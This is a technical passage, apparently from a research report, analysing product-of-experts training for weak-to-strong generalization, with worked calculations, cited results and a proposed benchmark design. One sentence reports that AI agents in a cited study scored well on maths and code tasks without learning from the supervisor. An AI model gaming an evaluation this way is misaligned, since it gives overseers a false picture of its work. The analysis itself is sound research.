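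The mixed loss recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost on MNLI but gave up half of the gain on non-entailed pairs. The average over the two halves of HANS fell only slightly, from 68.8% with the product alone to 67.9%.

On SQuAD, switching from the product alone to the mixed loss raised F1 from 83.1 to 86.5 on the ordinary data, and from 54.9 to 56.8 and from 58.4 to 61.0 on the two sets with misleading sentences. The added cross-entropy probably let the main model learn the useful information that TinyBERT had picked up on this task.

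With soft labels from the supervisor, the gradient on each logit is

$$(q_k-w_k)+\gamma\,(p_k-w_k),$$

where γ is the weight on cross-entropy, *p* is the student and *q* is its product with the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor gives a class 0.9. For an undecided student, *q* equals *w*, so the first term is zero and the second pulls the student up toward 0.9. For a student already at 0.9, the second term is zero, but *q* is about 0.99, so the first term pulls the student down. Training therefore ends somewhere between the uniform student and the copy. With γ = 0.3, it ends at 0.71. In the running example, where the supervisor gives the true class only 0.3, the student ends at 0.45 and has adopted the mistake with less confidence.

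Sanh and colleagues compare their mixed loss to annealing, since both move the main model back toward ordinary training. But the two treat very confident labels differently. If the supervisor assigns a class a probability of 0.99, the student ends up assigning it 0.96 with the mixed loss and 0.71 with annealing at a power of 0.8. The mixed loss therefore almost fully preserves the supervisor's most confident mistakes, which the proposal most needs to weaken.

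With hard labels in a two-class task, cross-entropy adds 0.15 to the push on an undecided student. When the supervisor's confidence is 0.99, the push rises from 0.01 to 0.16, so the student still learns something from even the most confident labels. As with annealing, the student ends up copying the supervisor if training continues.

### Calibrating the expert

Xiong and colleagues calibrate the expert after training it and before using it, and they try two methods. Temperature scaling divides all of the expert's logits by one number, *T*, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on labelled data. This is the same as raising its probabilities to the power 1/*T*, which is annealing with a fixed power. An overconfident expert gets a *T* above 1. Dirichlet calibration applies a linear transformation to the log-probabilities, so it can also change the expert's top choice.

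Calibration worked well for the overconfident expert that Utama and colleagues had designed:

| Expert | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 82.1% | 69.9% |
| Dirichlet calibration | 82.3% | 70.7% |

Both scores went up, whereas annealing and the mixed loss had raised one and lowered the other. But the gains on HANS are within the variation between runs. HANS accuracy also rose with the word-overlap expert, from 68.1% to 69.1% with temperature scaling and to 70.7% with Dirichlet calibration. However, Dirichlet calibration also raised that expert's own accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, so better confidence estimates may not be the only reason for the gain. Xiong and colleagues found no consistent improvement on image classification.

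Calibrating the supervisor requires trusted labels, because calibration aligns confidence with correctness relative to the labels in the calibration set (*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, 2026). The supervisor's own hard labels would be no use, since its predictions match all of them.

Even if the team has enough trusted labels to choose *T*, temperature scaling can't correct any of the supervisor's answers. If the supervisor gives a wrong class a probability of 0.95, *T* = 2 lowers it to 0.81, and no positive *T* lowers it below 0.5.

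The effect on a student trained with soft labels depends on whether the team calibrates the labels as well. If it does, the labels and the expert still match, so the student ends uniform. If it calibrates only the expert, the best student becomes

$$p^* \propto w^{\,1-1/T}.$$

If an overconfident supervisor is right 75% of the time when it assigns its choice a probability of 0.9, calibration gives *T* = 2, and the student ends up assigning that choice 0.75. If an underconfident supervisor is right 90% of the time when it assigns its choice 0.75, calibration gives *T* = 0.5, and the student ends up assigning that choice 0.25. The student then rejects the supervisor's answer on all of these inputs, although 90% of the answers are right.

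With hard labels, the discount can't improve the mix of labels if the supervisor is calibrated, because it never lowers such a supervisor's weighted error rate.

Some calibration methods can correct answers. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) describes Platt scaling, which multiplies a two-class model's logit by one number and adds another. If a supervisor says "positive" too often, a negative constant would turn its least certain positives into negatives. The same constant applies to every input, however, so it can't pick out a misread double negative from other sentences with the same score. The correction also comes from the trusted labels, and the team could use the corrected predictions as training labels without any product. (With only weak labels, the paper replaces the usual calibration loss with a corrected one for each kind of weak supervision.)

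### Making the expert's weight trainable

Clark and colleagues developed a variant called learned-mixin, in which the power on the expert varies from example to example:

$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p+g(x)\log b\big).$$

*g(x)* is a positive weight computed from the main model's last hidden layer and learned along with the model. Training is nearly ordinary when *g(x)* is near 0 and uses the plain product of experts when *g(x)* is 1.

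They designed this variant for cases where the main model can detect when the expert is unreliable, as in their "Dependent" experiment with two artificial tokens. Where the first token was random, the main model gave the hinted class only 22.5% under the plain product and 34.5% under learned-mixin, which is close to an unbiased model's one third. The expert's weight was 0.00 on those examples and averaged 1.91 on the others. Accuracy on test data with random tokens rose from 71.9% to 75.8%.

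On real data, the weight often shrank toward zero everywhere, which left the main model free to learn the bias. Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the entropy of the weighted expert, which favours larger weights. On SQuAD, the penalty raised the average weight from 0.13 to 5.16. F1 on one of the sets with misleading sentences rose from 42.3 to 51.8, while F1 on the ordinary data fell from 80.4 to 75.9. They chose the strength of the penalty using the test sets, so these gains are probably overstated. On HANS, BERT scored higher with the plain product (67.9%) than with learned-mixin, with the penalty (66.2%) or without it (64.0%).

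The penalty also helped on VQA-CP, a picture question-answering dataset whose common answers differ between training and testing. Accuracy was 39.2% with ordinary training, 48.7% with learned-mixin and 52.1% with the penalty added. But *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that on the more balanced VQA v2 dataset, the penalty lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 56.4%, and from 81.2% to 65.1% on yes/no questions.

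*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) offers a likely explanation. In VQA-CP, answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test set, and vice versa, so a model can gain accuracy by avoiding the usual answers without understanding the pictures any better. The paper lists learned-mixin among the methods that benefit from this.

With soft labels from the supervisor, the data do not determine the expert's weight *g*. For any *g*, the best student is proportional to $w^{1-g}$, and multiplying it by the expert's $w^{g}$ gives back *w*. A student that copies the supervisor (*g* = 0), a uniform student (*g* = 1) and one that reverses the supervisor's ranking of the labels (*g* = 2) therefore all reach the same minimum loss. The starting values and how fast the weight changes compared with the student determine which one training produces.

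The entropy penalty breaks this tie the wrong way, by favouring a larger *g*. Unless the supervisor gives every class the same probability, raising *g* makes the weighted expert more certain, which lowers the penalty. The rest of the loss can stay at its minimum as *g* grows, so even a tiny penalty pushes *g* up without limit. With two classes, if the supervisor gives one class 0.9, the student's best probability for that class is 0.1 at *g* = 2 and about 0.01 at *g* = 3. The student therefore learns to confidently predict the opposite class, and is wrong wherever the supervisor is right.

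With hard labels, the weight grows even without a penalty. The supervisor's top choice is always the training label, so increasing the weight lowers the loss on every example. When the supervisor's confidence is 0.9, the gradient on an undecided student falls from 0.10 at *g* = 1 to 0.01 at *g* = 2. In the "Dependent" experiment, the weight could fall to zero because the expert's hints often disagreed with the human labels, but here there are no such disagreements to lower the weight.

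### Back toward plain training

Annealing, temperature scaling and learned-mixin all change the power to which the expert is raised, and the mixed loss has a similar effect. The next table compares several settings. The second column shows the student's end point for a class that the supervisor gives a soft label of 0.9. The third shows the weighted error rate with hard labels at the start of training, for the earlier example of a calibrated supervisor with three confidence levels and 16% wrong labels.

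| Setting | End point with soft label 0.9 | Weighted error rate with hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Power 1.5 | 0.25 | 35.2% |
| Power 1 (plain product) | 0.50 | 29.7% |
| Power 0.8 | 0.61 | 26.8% |
| Product plus 0.3 × cross-entropy | 0.71 | 23.1% |
| Power 0.5 | 0.75 | 22.0% |
| Power 0 (ordinary training) | 0.90 | 16.0% |
| Power −1 | 0.99 | 13.4% |

The error rate falls steadily as the expert gets weaker, so the best proposed repair is to remove the expert entirely. The method in the last row goes further and gives confident labels extra weight. This improves the average label, but it reinforces the supervisor's confident mistakes and does the opposite of discounting what the supervisor already predicts.

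Ordinary training limits the damage from the supervisor's errors but does not remove it. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its theoretical framework, training on weak labels does not converge on the true answers even with unlimited data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's accuracy and calibration that come mainly from the weak model and the training objective. It recommends using a more accurate, better calibrated weak model and warns against training on that model's labels for too long.

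None of the four repairs distinguishes wrong labels from correct ones. Suppose a supervisor gives 0.95 both to its correct answers on ordinary sentences and to its wrong answers on double negatives. Every fixed setting in the table discounts the two kinds of label equally. A trainable weight could treat them differently, but the supervisor's own labels contain no evidence that it is less reliable on double negatives.

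## Choosing a different expert or a different source of labels

The product method requires the expert to differ from the source of the labels. A team can create this difference by changing either one. As before, the calculations are new and their numbers are invented unless a source is named.

### An expert that sees only a suspected cause

The option closest to the original method keeps the weak labels and trains an expert to predict them from one suspected cause of error. For example, if the supervisor picks the better of two answers and the team suspects that it favours long ones, the expert receives only the lengths of the two answers.

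Suppose the supervisor favours the longer answer 70% of the time, so the expert gives the longer answer a probability of 0.7 in every pair. If the supervisor's soft label for the longer answer is 0.9, the student learns a probability of 0.79 for that answer. If the soft label is only 0.6, the student learns 0.39 and so prefers the shorter answer. Length alone would have produced a soft label of 0.7, so the content of this second pair apparently counts against the longer answer.

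That reasoning treats the whole link between length and preference as error. If trusted labels show that the longer answer is better in 58% of pairs, the team can multiply the student's probabilities for the longer and shorter answers by 0.58 and 0.42 and rescale, which raises the longer answer's probability from 0.39 to 0.47. Without such labels, the team has to guess how much of the link is legitimate.

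Reward models, which score answers so that developers can train a language model to write better ones, have a well-known length bias. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. They then trained the reward model to stay accurate while making its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions. This isn't a product loss, but it has the same aim and depends on the same guess. The table gives the reward models' agreement with human preferences:

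| Reward model | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

Overall accuracy barely moved, because the gains on one kind of pair offset the losses on the other. But when the corrected models chose the best of eight answers, the length-adjusted win rate against a fixed reference rose from 68.3% to 72.6% with Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% with Gemma. Zhao and colleagues concede that people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, for instance when they ask for detail. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) similarly reports that two existing length corrections often lowered accuracy on pairs where the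 preferred answer was longer.

The product loss has a weaker record on this problem. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters alongside an expert with 560 million. They added random noise to the expert's input to disrupt the meaning of the text, hoping that mostly information about length would remain. They discarded the expert before using the reward model.

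*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) later compared this method with an ordinary reward model, using each to train two language models. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the product method scored 63.1% against the ordinary reward model's 63.3% on one language model, and 57.9% against 56.9% on the other. On a test that adjusts for length, the product method had lower win rates on both, 11.4% against 13.2% and 3.3% against 3.9%.

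Their training data may be part of the reason. The preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt), yet an ordinary reward model gave longer answers higher scores. An expert that predicts these labels from length would probably learn to favour short answers, and the product would then push the main model toward long ones. An expert fitted to labels removes only biases that the labels contain. A weak supervisor's labels contain its biases, but a student may have others from pretraining.

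Even a correct guess covers only one cause. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised length while training a small language model with a reward model. Average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model also began to express more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither of these last two changes. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to rule out a shift of this kind. A student trained against a length expert could likewise rely more on the supervisor's other mistakes.

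A team that doesn't suspect a particular bias could start with how people collected the data and which groups it describes. Liu and colleagues mention both as sources of systematic bias in weak teachers. But trying many cues and keeping whichever best predicts the weak labels would be a mistake, because good evidence for the right answer also predicts them.

### An expert that learns only what is easy

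A team that can't name a cause can limit the expert's capacity or training instead. Utama and colleagues based their briefly trained expert on an experiment with an artificial cue. They added a number representing a label to 30% of MNLI's sentence pairs, and the number matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of those pairs. BERT learned this shortcut before it learned the task. Early in training, it was right on nearly every test pair with a correct number and wrong on nearly every pair with a misleading one.

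The way they limited the training also mattered. A single pass over 5,000 pairs produced a model whose confidence was mostly around 0.4, barely above the one third expected from random guessing. So they settled on several passes over a smaller sample, which produced the overconfident expert described earlier.

A pattern that a model picks up this quickly is often a shortcut when the labels come from humans, but with weak labels it could just as well be the part of the task that the supervisor gets right. For example, a supervisor that labels film reviews might correctly mark 95% of plainly enthusiastic reviews as positive, but also wrongly mark 95% of sarcastic ones as positive. A small expert learns the enthusiastic vocabulary and gives those reviews a 0.9 probability of being positive, but it is undecided about the sarcastic ones. If the student treats all reviews of one kind alike, its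 probability of "positive" ends at 0.68 for the enthusiastic reviews and 0.95 for the sarcastic ones, so product-of-experts training has made it less confident where the supervisor was right without reducing the supervisor's error on sarcasm.

The result is better if the supervisor's mistakes are easier to learn than its correct judgements. Suppose the supervisor calls any review with the word "incredible" positive, and the expert learns this rule before anything else. The discount then falls mainly on labels that come from the rule. The choice of expert therefore depends on how simple the mistakes are, which can't be determined from the weak labels. The expert also has to be clearly weaker than the supervisor. If it can reproduce nearly all the weak labels, the team is in effect using the supervisor as its own expert.

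In *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to make bias experts more selective. An ordinary classifier's probabilities sum to one, so evidence against two classes raises the probability of the third. A neutral sentence pair with no negation and little word overlap can get a high "neutral" probability by elimination, even though it contains no shortcut for that label, and product-of-experts training then discounts a useful example.

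To solve this, Jeon and colleagues train a separate yes/no expert for each class, such as "contradiction or not", using a first biased model to weight the training examples. For the contradiction expert, true contradictions count more if they are easy for the first model, and other pairs count more if they are hard for it. This encourages the expert to learn shortcuts to contradiction without learning shortcuts to the other labels. They then turn the experts' outputs into one distribution and use it in the product, with some ordinary cross-entropy added.

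| Training | MNLI | HANS | Question pairs (QQP) | Misleading question pairs (PAWS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 62.4% | 91.0% | 33.5% |
| One small expert (Sanh and colleagues' method) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 88.0% | 46.4% |
| One expert per class | 82.7% | 72.6% | 86.8% | 58.1% |

The last two columns come from a two-class task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Elimination is no problem with two classes, since evidence against one is evidence for the other, so the gain on this task probably comes from the weighting. This is relevant because many weak-to-strong tasks also have two classes. But all of these experts were trained on human labels. On weak labels, the weighting would make each expert concentrate on whatever is easy to learn in the supervisor's answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

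### A second weak supervisor

Two weak supervisors disagree on some inputs, which looks like the gap the method needs. Let one provide soft labels and the other serve as the expert. The student's best prediction is the first supervisor's distribution divided by the second's:

| Label source gives class A | Expert gives class A | Student's end point for class A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
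| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.21 |

The student learns how the first supervisor differs from the second, which serves as the expert. It loses their shared mistakes, but also their shared knowledge, which is usually much larger. In the last row, both supervisors favour class A, but the student chooses the other class because the expert is more confident in A than the first supervisor is.

With hard labels, the student copies the first supervisor if training runs long enough, but the early emphasis on labels the expert disagrees with is harmful. Suppose both supervisors are right 80% of the time with constant confidence 0.8, and their mistakes in a two-class task are independent. The discount gives a label four times as much weight when the expert disagrees with it as when it agrees, and half of the labels it disagrees with are wrong. This raises the weighted error rate from 20% to about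 35%. Using the first supervisor as its own expert would keep the rate at 20%, because its confidence is constant.

A simpler use of the same two models is to keep only the labels they agree on. In this example they agree on 68% of the inputs, and 94% of those labels are right. Real supervisors often make the same mistakes, so the share of correct labels would be lower in practice.

Comparing supervisors doesn't reveal the mistakes they share. Li and Cai show that, for numerical labels, this shared error affects how much weight each supervisor should get. They give two situations in which the weak labels are identical, but the best weight on the first supervisor is 5/8 in one and 3/8 in the other. A small number of trusted labels can be enough to choose the weights. For squared error and a linear student, the expected loss from choosing the weights imperfectly is at most proportional to the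 number of supervisors minus one, divided by the number of trusted labels. With two supervisors, the team has to estimate only one quantity.

A second supervisor makes sense as the bias expert if it has the first supervisor's faults but lacks its knowledge. Such a model would in effect be a cruder version of the first, and the team would need trusted labels to confirm that it had those faults.

### Standing in for a human supervisor

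People usually give an answer without a probability for each class, so a human supervisor can't directly serve as the expert. The team has to fit a model to the human labels and use its probabilities instead. This model never matches a person exactly. Some of the labels it fails to predict are judgements that required knowledge it lacks, and these are worth learning. Others are random slips or systematic mistakes too subtle for the model to capture.

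A labeler's slips can strongly influence the student, because the product gives the most weight to labels that contradict a confident expert. Suppose a person labels a hundred easy examples that look alike to the student and accidentally mislabels three. If a calibrated stand-in gives the right class 0.97, the three slips cancel the 97 correct answers, and the student stays undecided. If the stand-in is overconfident at 0.99, the student learns to give the right class only about 0.25.

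The team should at least fit the stand-in on one part of the labels and use it on another, as Utama and colleagues did with their expert. Otherwise, a large stand-in may memorise the labels, including the slips, and leave the student almost nothing to learn. Slips would still do some harm with this split, but having several people label each example would reduce them. The share of votes for each class could then serve as a soft label. But if the same shares also served as the expert, the student's predictions would end up uniform again.

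### Trusted labels with the supervisor as expert

The supervisor works much better as the expert when the labels come from another source. With trusted labels, a disagreement between the label and the supervisor usually means that the supervisor made a mistake. The student's best prediction is then the true distribution divided by the supervisor's, so the student learns to correct the supervisor's mistakes.

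On sentences with double negatives, the supervisor that misreads them assigns a probability of 0.95 to a class that is correct only 10% of the time. After training, the student assigns that class less than 0.01, which lowers its probability in the product of the two models to 0.10. On sentences where the supervisor's probabilities are already correct, the student's output is uniform, so the product equals the supervisor's probabilities.

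A uniform student is useless without the supervisor, and elsewhere the student alone can be worse than useless. Suppose the true probability of a class is 0.6 and the supervisor says 0.9. The student ends at

$$\frac{0.6/0.9}{0.6/0.9+0.4/0.1}\approx 0.14.$$

It chooses the wrong class on an input where the supervisor was merely too confident. Multiplying the two models together restores the correct answer:

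$$\frac{0.9\times0.14}{0.9\times0.14+0.1\times0.86}\approx 0.6.$$

The team therefore has to deploy the product of the two models. Discarding the expert makes sense when it has learned only a misleading cue, but a weak supervisor is mostly right, so discarding it removes most of the information needed to answer correctly.

This makes the method much like boosting, which trains each model in a series on what the earlier ones got wrong, then adds all of them together for prediction. It is also logistic regression with an offset, a known quantity that the regression adds to its score without fitting a coefficient. In the last example, the offset is the supervisor's log-odds of 2.20. The student adds −1.79, which gives a total of 0.41, or a probability of 0.6.

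Statisticians use the same idea to transfer a model from one population to another. *Hypothesis Transfer Learning via Transformation Functions* (2016) describes learning the difference between the old function and the new one instead of learning the new one from scratch. *On Hypothesis Transfer Learning of Functional Linear Models* (2022) adds a penalty on the size of the correction, so the combined model stays close to the old one where the new data provide little evidence for changing it. A similar penalty would suit the student. The student's predictions should also start out uniform, so that the product initially matches the supervisor's predictions.

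Deploying the product means running the supervisor on every new input, which is impractical if the supervisor is a person. An algorithm in *Transfer learning for causal forest* (2026) suggests a way to avoid this. It fits one model to the old data, fits a second to the first model's errors on the new data, and trains a final model on relabelled old data together with the new data. Similarly, a team could use the product to relabel its weakly labelled examples, then train a fresh student on them without the expert and deploy that student alone.

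### Correcting the supervisor or fine-tuning directly

A team with a few hundred trusted labels could also just fine-tune the student on them, perhaps after training it on weak labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured how well this works in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They priced trusted labels at $1 and weak labels at $0.10, and used a small model as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. Buying only weak labels was best for budgets up to $64. A mixture was best at a few hundred dollars, and from about $1,000 trusted labels alone did at least as well. On three of their datasets, average accuracy was 77% with a budget of $257 and nine in ten labels weak, and 87% with a budget of $4,097 and only trusted labels.

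Larger students needed fewer trusted labels. On a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten, while the weak labels were 70% accurate. Teaching such a student to correct that supervisor would be of little use, since the student can answer the questions itself.

Mallen and Belrose didn't test a product with the supervisor, so the choice between the two uses of trusted labels rests on theory. *Smoothness Adaptive Hypothesis Transfer Learning* (2024) splits the error of an offset method into the error in learning the old function and the error in learning the correction. A team can run a model supervisor on any input, so it has the old function exactly and only needs to learn the correction. The choice then depends on whether the correction is simpler than the task. A correction such as "reverse the answer after a double negative" is simple. But if the supervisor's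 mistakes are scattered over many kinds of input, a strong student may find it harder to predict them than to give the right answer.

Li and Cai give a rough estimate of when weak supervisors stop being worth using. They compare choosing the best mixture of weakly trained students with learning from trusted labels alone, and find that the mixture loses its advantage at about

$$n \approx \frac{\sigma^2\,(d_{\text{task}}-d_{\text{mix}})}{R}$$

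trusted labels. Here σ² is the noise in the trusted labels, *R* is the squared error left in the best mixture, and the two *d*'s measure how many quantities a learner has to estimate for the task and for the mixture. With σ² = 1, *R* = 0.5, and 201 quantities against one, the changeover comes at 400 labels. Halving *R* doubles this to 800, so a good supervisor stays useful for longer. The formula covers choosing a mixture and not fitting a correction on top of it, and it applies to numerical labels, so it is only a guide to the direction of the effect.

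The correction can also fail because of sampling. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, only about 20 of every 100 trusted labels contradict it, and the student learns where to depart from the supervisor mainly from those 20. Rare mistakes may not appear in the sample. If double negatives make up 1% of the inputs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

Mallen and Belrose tried buying trusted labels for the examples on which the weakly trained student was least certain. Accuracy at a budget of $257 rose from 77% to 79%, a gain about the size of the variation between runs. If the goal is to correct a supervisor, this strategy could miss the mistakes that matter most, which are the ones the supervisor makes confidently, so some of the trusted labels should go to inputs on which the supervisor is confident.

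The table below sets out a reasonable choice for each situation.

| Situation | Labels to train on | Expert | What to deploy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only weak labels, no known cause of error | Weak | None | Student | The student copies systematic mistakes |
| A suspected cause that should not affect the answer | Weak | Model that sees only that cause | Student | The guess is wrong, or another bias takes over |
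| Good reason to think the mistakes are simpler than the task | Weak | Small or briefly trained model | Student | The expert removes easy truths |
| Two weak supervisors | Weak labels on which they agree | None | Student | They share mistakes |
| A human supervisor and no trusted labels | Human, ideally several votes per example | None, or a model that sees only a suspected cause | Student | A full stand-in would amplify random slips |
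| A few trusted labels and a student that already knows the task | Weak, then trusted, or trusted alone | None | Student | Too few labels to bring out what the student knows |
| A few trusted labels and a good supervisor with simple, repeated mistakes | Trusted | The weak supervisor | Product, or a new student trained on its labels | Rare mistakes are missing from the trusted labels |
| Enough trusted labels to learn the task | Trusted | None | Student | Cost |

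## Testing the choice on a weak-to-strong benchmark

The argument against using a supervisor as the bias expert for its own labels is based mostly on calculation, but a team could test it with a few dozen fine-tuning runs. Wen and colleagues have released a test environment with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. One run takes less than two hours. The environment covers three two-class tasks: comparing chat replies, checking maths solutions and checking code. The chat task is the best choice because the AI agents in that study found ways to do well on the other two without learning anything from the supervisor. On the maths problems, for example, the most frequent answer was often correct.

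The numerical examples below are invented unless a source is named.

### Checks that need no true labels

A team can rule out some set-ups before looking at any true labels. It should first count how often the expert's top class matches the training label. For a supervisor paired with its own hard labels, this agreement rate must be 100%. A lower rate means the labels and the expert's probabilities come from different runs or settings. With soft labels, the team should compare the probabilities, because even a small mismatch can determine which class the student favours. For any other expert, the agreement rate shows how closely that expert matches the supervisor.

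The next two checks use only the supervisor's confidences. The first is the effective sample size, with each hard label weighted by one minus its confidence. Suppose 90% of the labels have confidence 0.99 and the rest have 0.6. The effective sample size is then 15% of the actual sample size, so 10,000 labels count as about 1,500. The second check is the share of the weight on the confident labels, which in this example make up 90% of the data but have 18% of the weight. If the supervisor is calibrated and the task has two classes, the expected share of the weight on wrong labels is $\sum u_i^2 / \sum u_i$, where $u_i$ is the weight of label *i*. Here it is 33%, although only 4.9% of the labels are wrong.

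During training, the team should check whether the student drifts toward uniform answers by tracking the probability it assigns to its own top class, averaged over held-out inputs. The average probability of one fixed class doesn't help, since on balanced data it is near 0.5 even for an excellent model. The team also has to measure the student alone. With soft labels, the product of the two models can match the labels perfectly while the student loses everything it had learned, so the training loss can't reveal the problem.

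Passing these checks doesn't show that the method works. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical weak labels. Any rule for telling whether the student has beaten its supervisor without using true labels is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

### The training arms

The full comparison needs a test set with trusted labels and a student trained on true labels to set the ceiling. With five random seeds for each trained arm, it takes fifty runs, or roughly a hundred hours of computing.

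| Arm | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Untrained student, answering from a prompt | Reference point |
| True labels | Ceiling |
| Plain training, soft labels | Beats the supervisor but copies some of its mistakes |
| Plain training, hard labels | The same, with more copying if training runs long |
| Uniform expert | Identical to plain training |
| Supervisor as expert, soft labels | Confidence falls toward 0.5; accuracy may hold at first, then becomes erratic |
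| Supervisor as expert, hard labels | Slower copying; worse than shuffled confidences early on, close to plain training in the end |
| Shuffled confidences, hard labels | Slower copying, with no extra weight on wrong labels |
| Low-capacity expert | Better than plain training only if the supervisor's mistakes are easier to learn than its correct judgements |
| Confidence loss | Better than plain training if the student is much stronger than the supervisor |
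| Confident labels first | Better than plain training if confidence is a good guide to accuracy |

The uniform expert tests the code. With the same seed and order of examples, its results should match those of plain training up to rounding. A mismatch points to a mistake in how the code handles the student's outputs, such as using probabilities where the formula needs logits. But a uniform expert can't reveal a mistake in the supervisor's values. It also can't show that someone has evaluated the product instead of the student, because the two are the same in this arm. The team should also work through one example by hand. With two classes, if the supervisor gives one of them 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, the product should be about 0.63.

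The arm with shuffled confidences separates two ways the discount can hurt training. The discount shrinks the training signal and makes it uneven, which would do some harm even if it fell on examples at random. It also shifts weight toward wrong labels whenever the supervisor is less confident in its mistakes. Shuffling removes only the second effect. The difference between plain training and the shuffled arm then measures the harm from lost data, and the difference between the shuffled arm and the arm with unshuffled confidences measures the harm from misdirected weight.

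When shuffling, the team should keep each example's label and replace the expert's confidence in it with the expert's confidence in another example's label. The expert then still agrees with every label, and the effective sample size at the start is unchanged. If the team exchanged the expert's full predictions among the examples, the expert would contradict about half of the labels in a balanced two-class task, and those labels would get extra weight.

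This arm also guards against a misleading success, because when plain training goes on too long, any method that slows the student down can look like an improvement. The shuffled discount slows it down by a similar amount, so the real supervisor has to beat the shuffled version too. If it wins by more than the variation between seeds, either its confidences contain something useful that the theory doesn't account for, or it is more confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers. The second explanation can be checked against the trusted test labels.

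For the low-capacity expert, the team can train a small model on each half of the weakly labelled data and use its predictions on the other half.

### Scoring the arms

Performance gap recovered (PGR) gives the overall result, but it can't show how the student achieved it. For that, the team needs the student's agreement with the supervisor, measured separately where the supervisor is right and where it is wrong. Let *a* be the supervisor's accuracy, *r* the agreement rate where it is right and *s* the agreement rate where it is wrong. In a two-class task, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right, so

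$$\text{student's accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-s).$$

Suppose the supervisor is 80% accurate and the ceiling is 90%. One student agrees with 95% of the supervisor's correct answers and 70% of its mistakes. Another agrees with 90% of the correct answers and 50% of the mistakes. Both students are 82% accurate and have a PGR of 0.2, but the first agrees with the supervisor on 90% of all inputs and the second on 82%. The second student copies far fewer mistakes but also rejects more correct answers. At this supervisor accuracy, a one-point drop in agreement with the correct answers lowers the student's accuracy four times as much as a one-point drop in agreement with the mistakes raises it.

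Small test sets make these scores noisy. With 2,000 test inputs, this supervisor would be wrong on only 400, so an agreement rate near 50% on those 400 would have a standard error of 2.5 points. PGR is also sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the gap is narrow. Here, a one-point change moves it by 0.1.

The untrained student belongs in the comparison because PGR measures improvement over the supervisor's accuracy rather than over the student's own starting accuracy. In multiple-choice tests by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, an OLMo 2 student with 13 billion parameters scored 73.8% without training. Its supervisor scored 43.1%, and training the student on true labels raised its score to 81.2%. The untrained student therefore had a PGR of about 0.81. A product loss that teaches the student nothing could get a similar PGR if training stopped before it changed many of the student's original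 answers.

### When to stop training

The stopping rule can change the ranking of the arms. On their language tasks, Burns and colleagues stopped training according to accuracy on held-out weak labels, the only labels a real team would have. When they used true labels to choose the best stopping point, PGR was about 10 percentage points higher than with weak labels and about 15 points higher than at the end of training. On chat preferences, stopping by true labels gained about 5 points over the end of training. They call stopping by true labels cheating and use it only to show how much the students had overfitted to their supervisors' errors.

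A rule based on weak labels favours the student that best copies the supervisor, which is a problem in a test that measures copying. The team should therefore save every arm at the same fixed steps and report the whole curve and the final result. It would support the theory if the supervisor arm with hard labels is behind the shuffled arm early in training and both approach plain training later.

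In the simplified networks that Oliveira and Paquette analyse, even a student whose training stops at the best time may fall short of the best possible improvement if the target combines simple and complex patterns, because these can require different stopping times.

### The confidence loss

The main method to beat is the confidence loss from the 2023 study by Burns and colleagues. It adds a second target, the student's own current answer, to the weak label:

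$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f_t(x)).$$

CE is cross-entropy, $f(x)$ is the student's probability for one of the two classes, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. The student's hardened answer, $\hat f_t(x)$, is 1 if its probability is above a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. The weight α starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The threshold adjusts so that exactly half of the probabilities in each batch lie above it, which keeps the student from drifting toward a single answer when the classes are balanced. This balancing made little difference for most pairs of models but helped considerably for a few.

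The loss equals cross-entropy against a mixture of the two targets. Suppose the supervisor gives the true class 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and α and the threshold are both 0.5. The student's 0.8 is above the threshold, so it is rounded up to 1, and the mixed target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Training therefore lowers the student's probability from 0.8 to 0.65, and the student still gives the right answer. Plain training on the soft label would lower it to 0.3, and the product loss with the supervisor as expert would lower it to 0.5.

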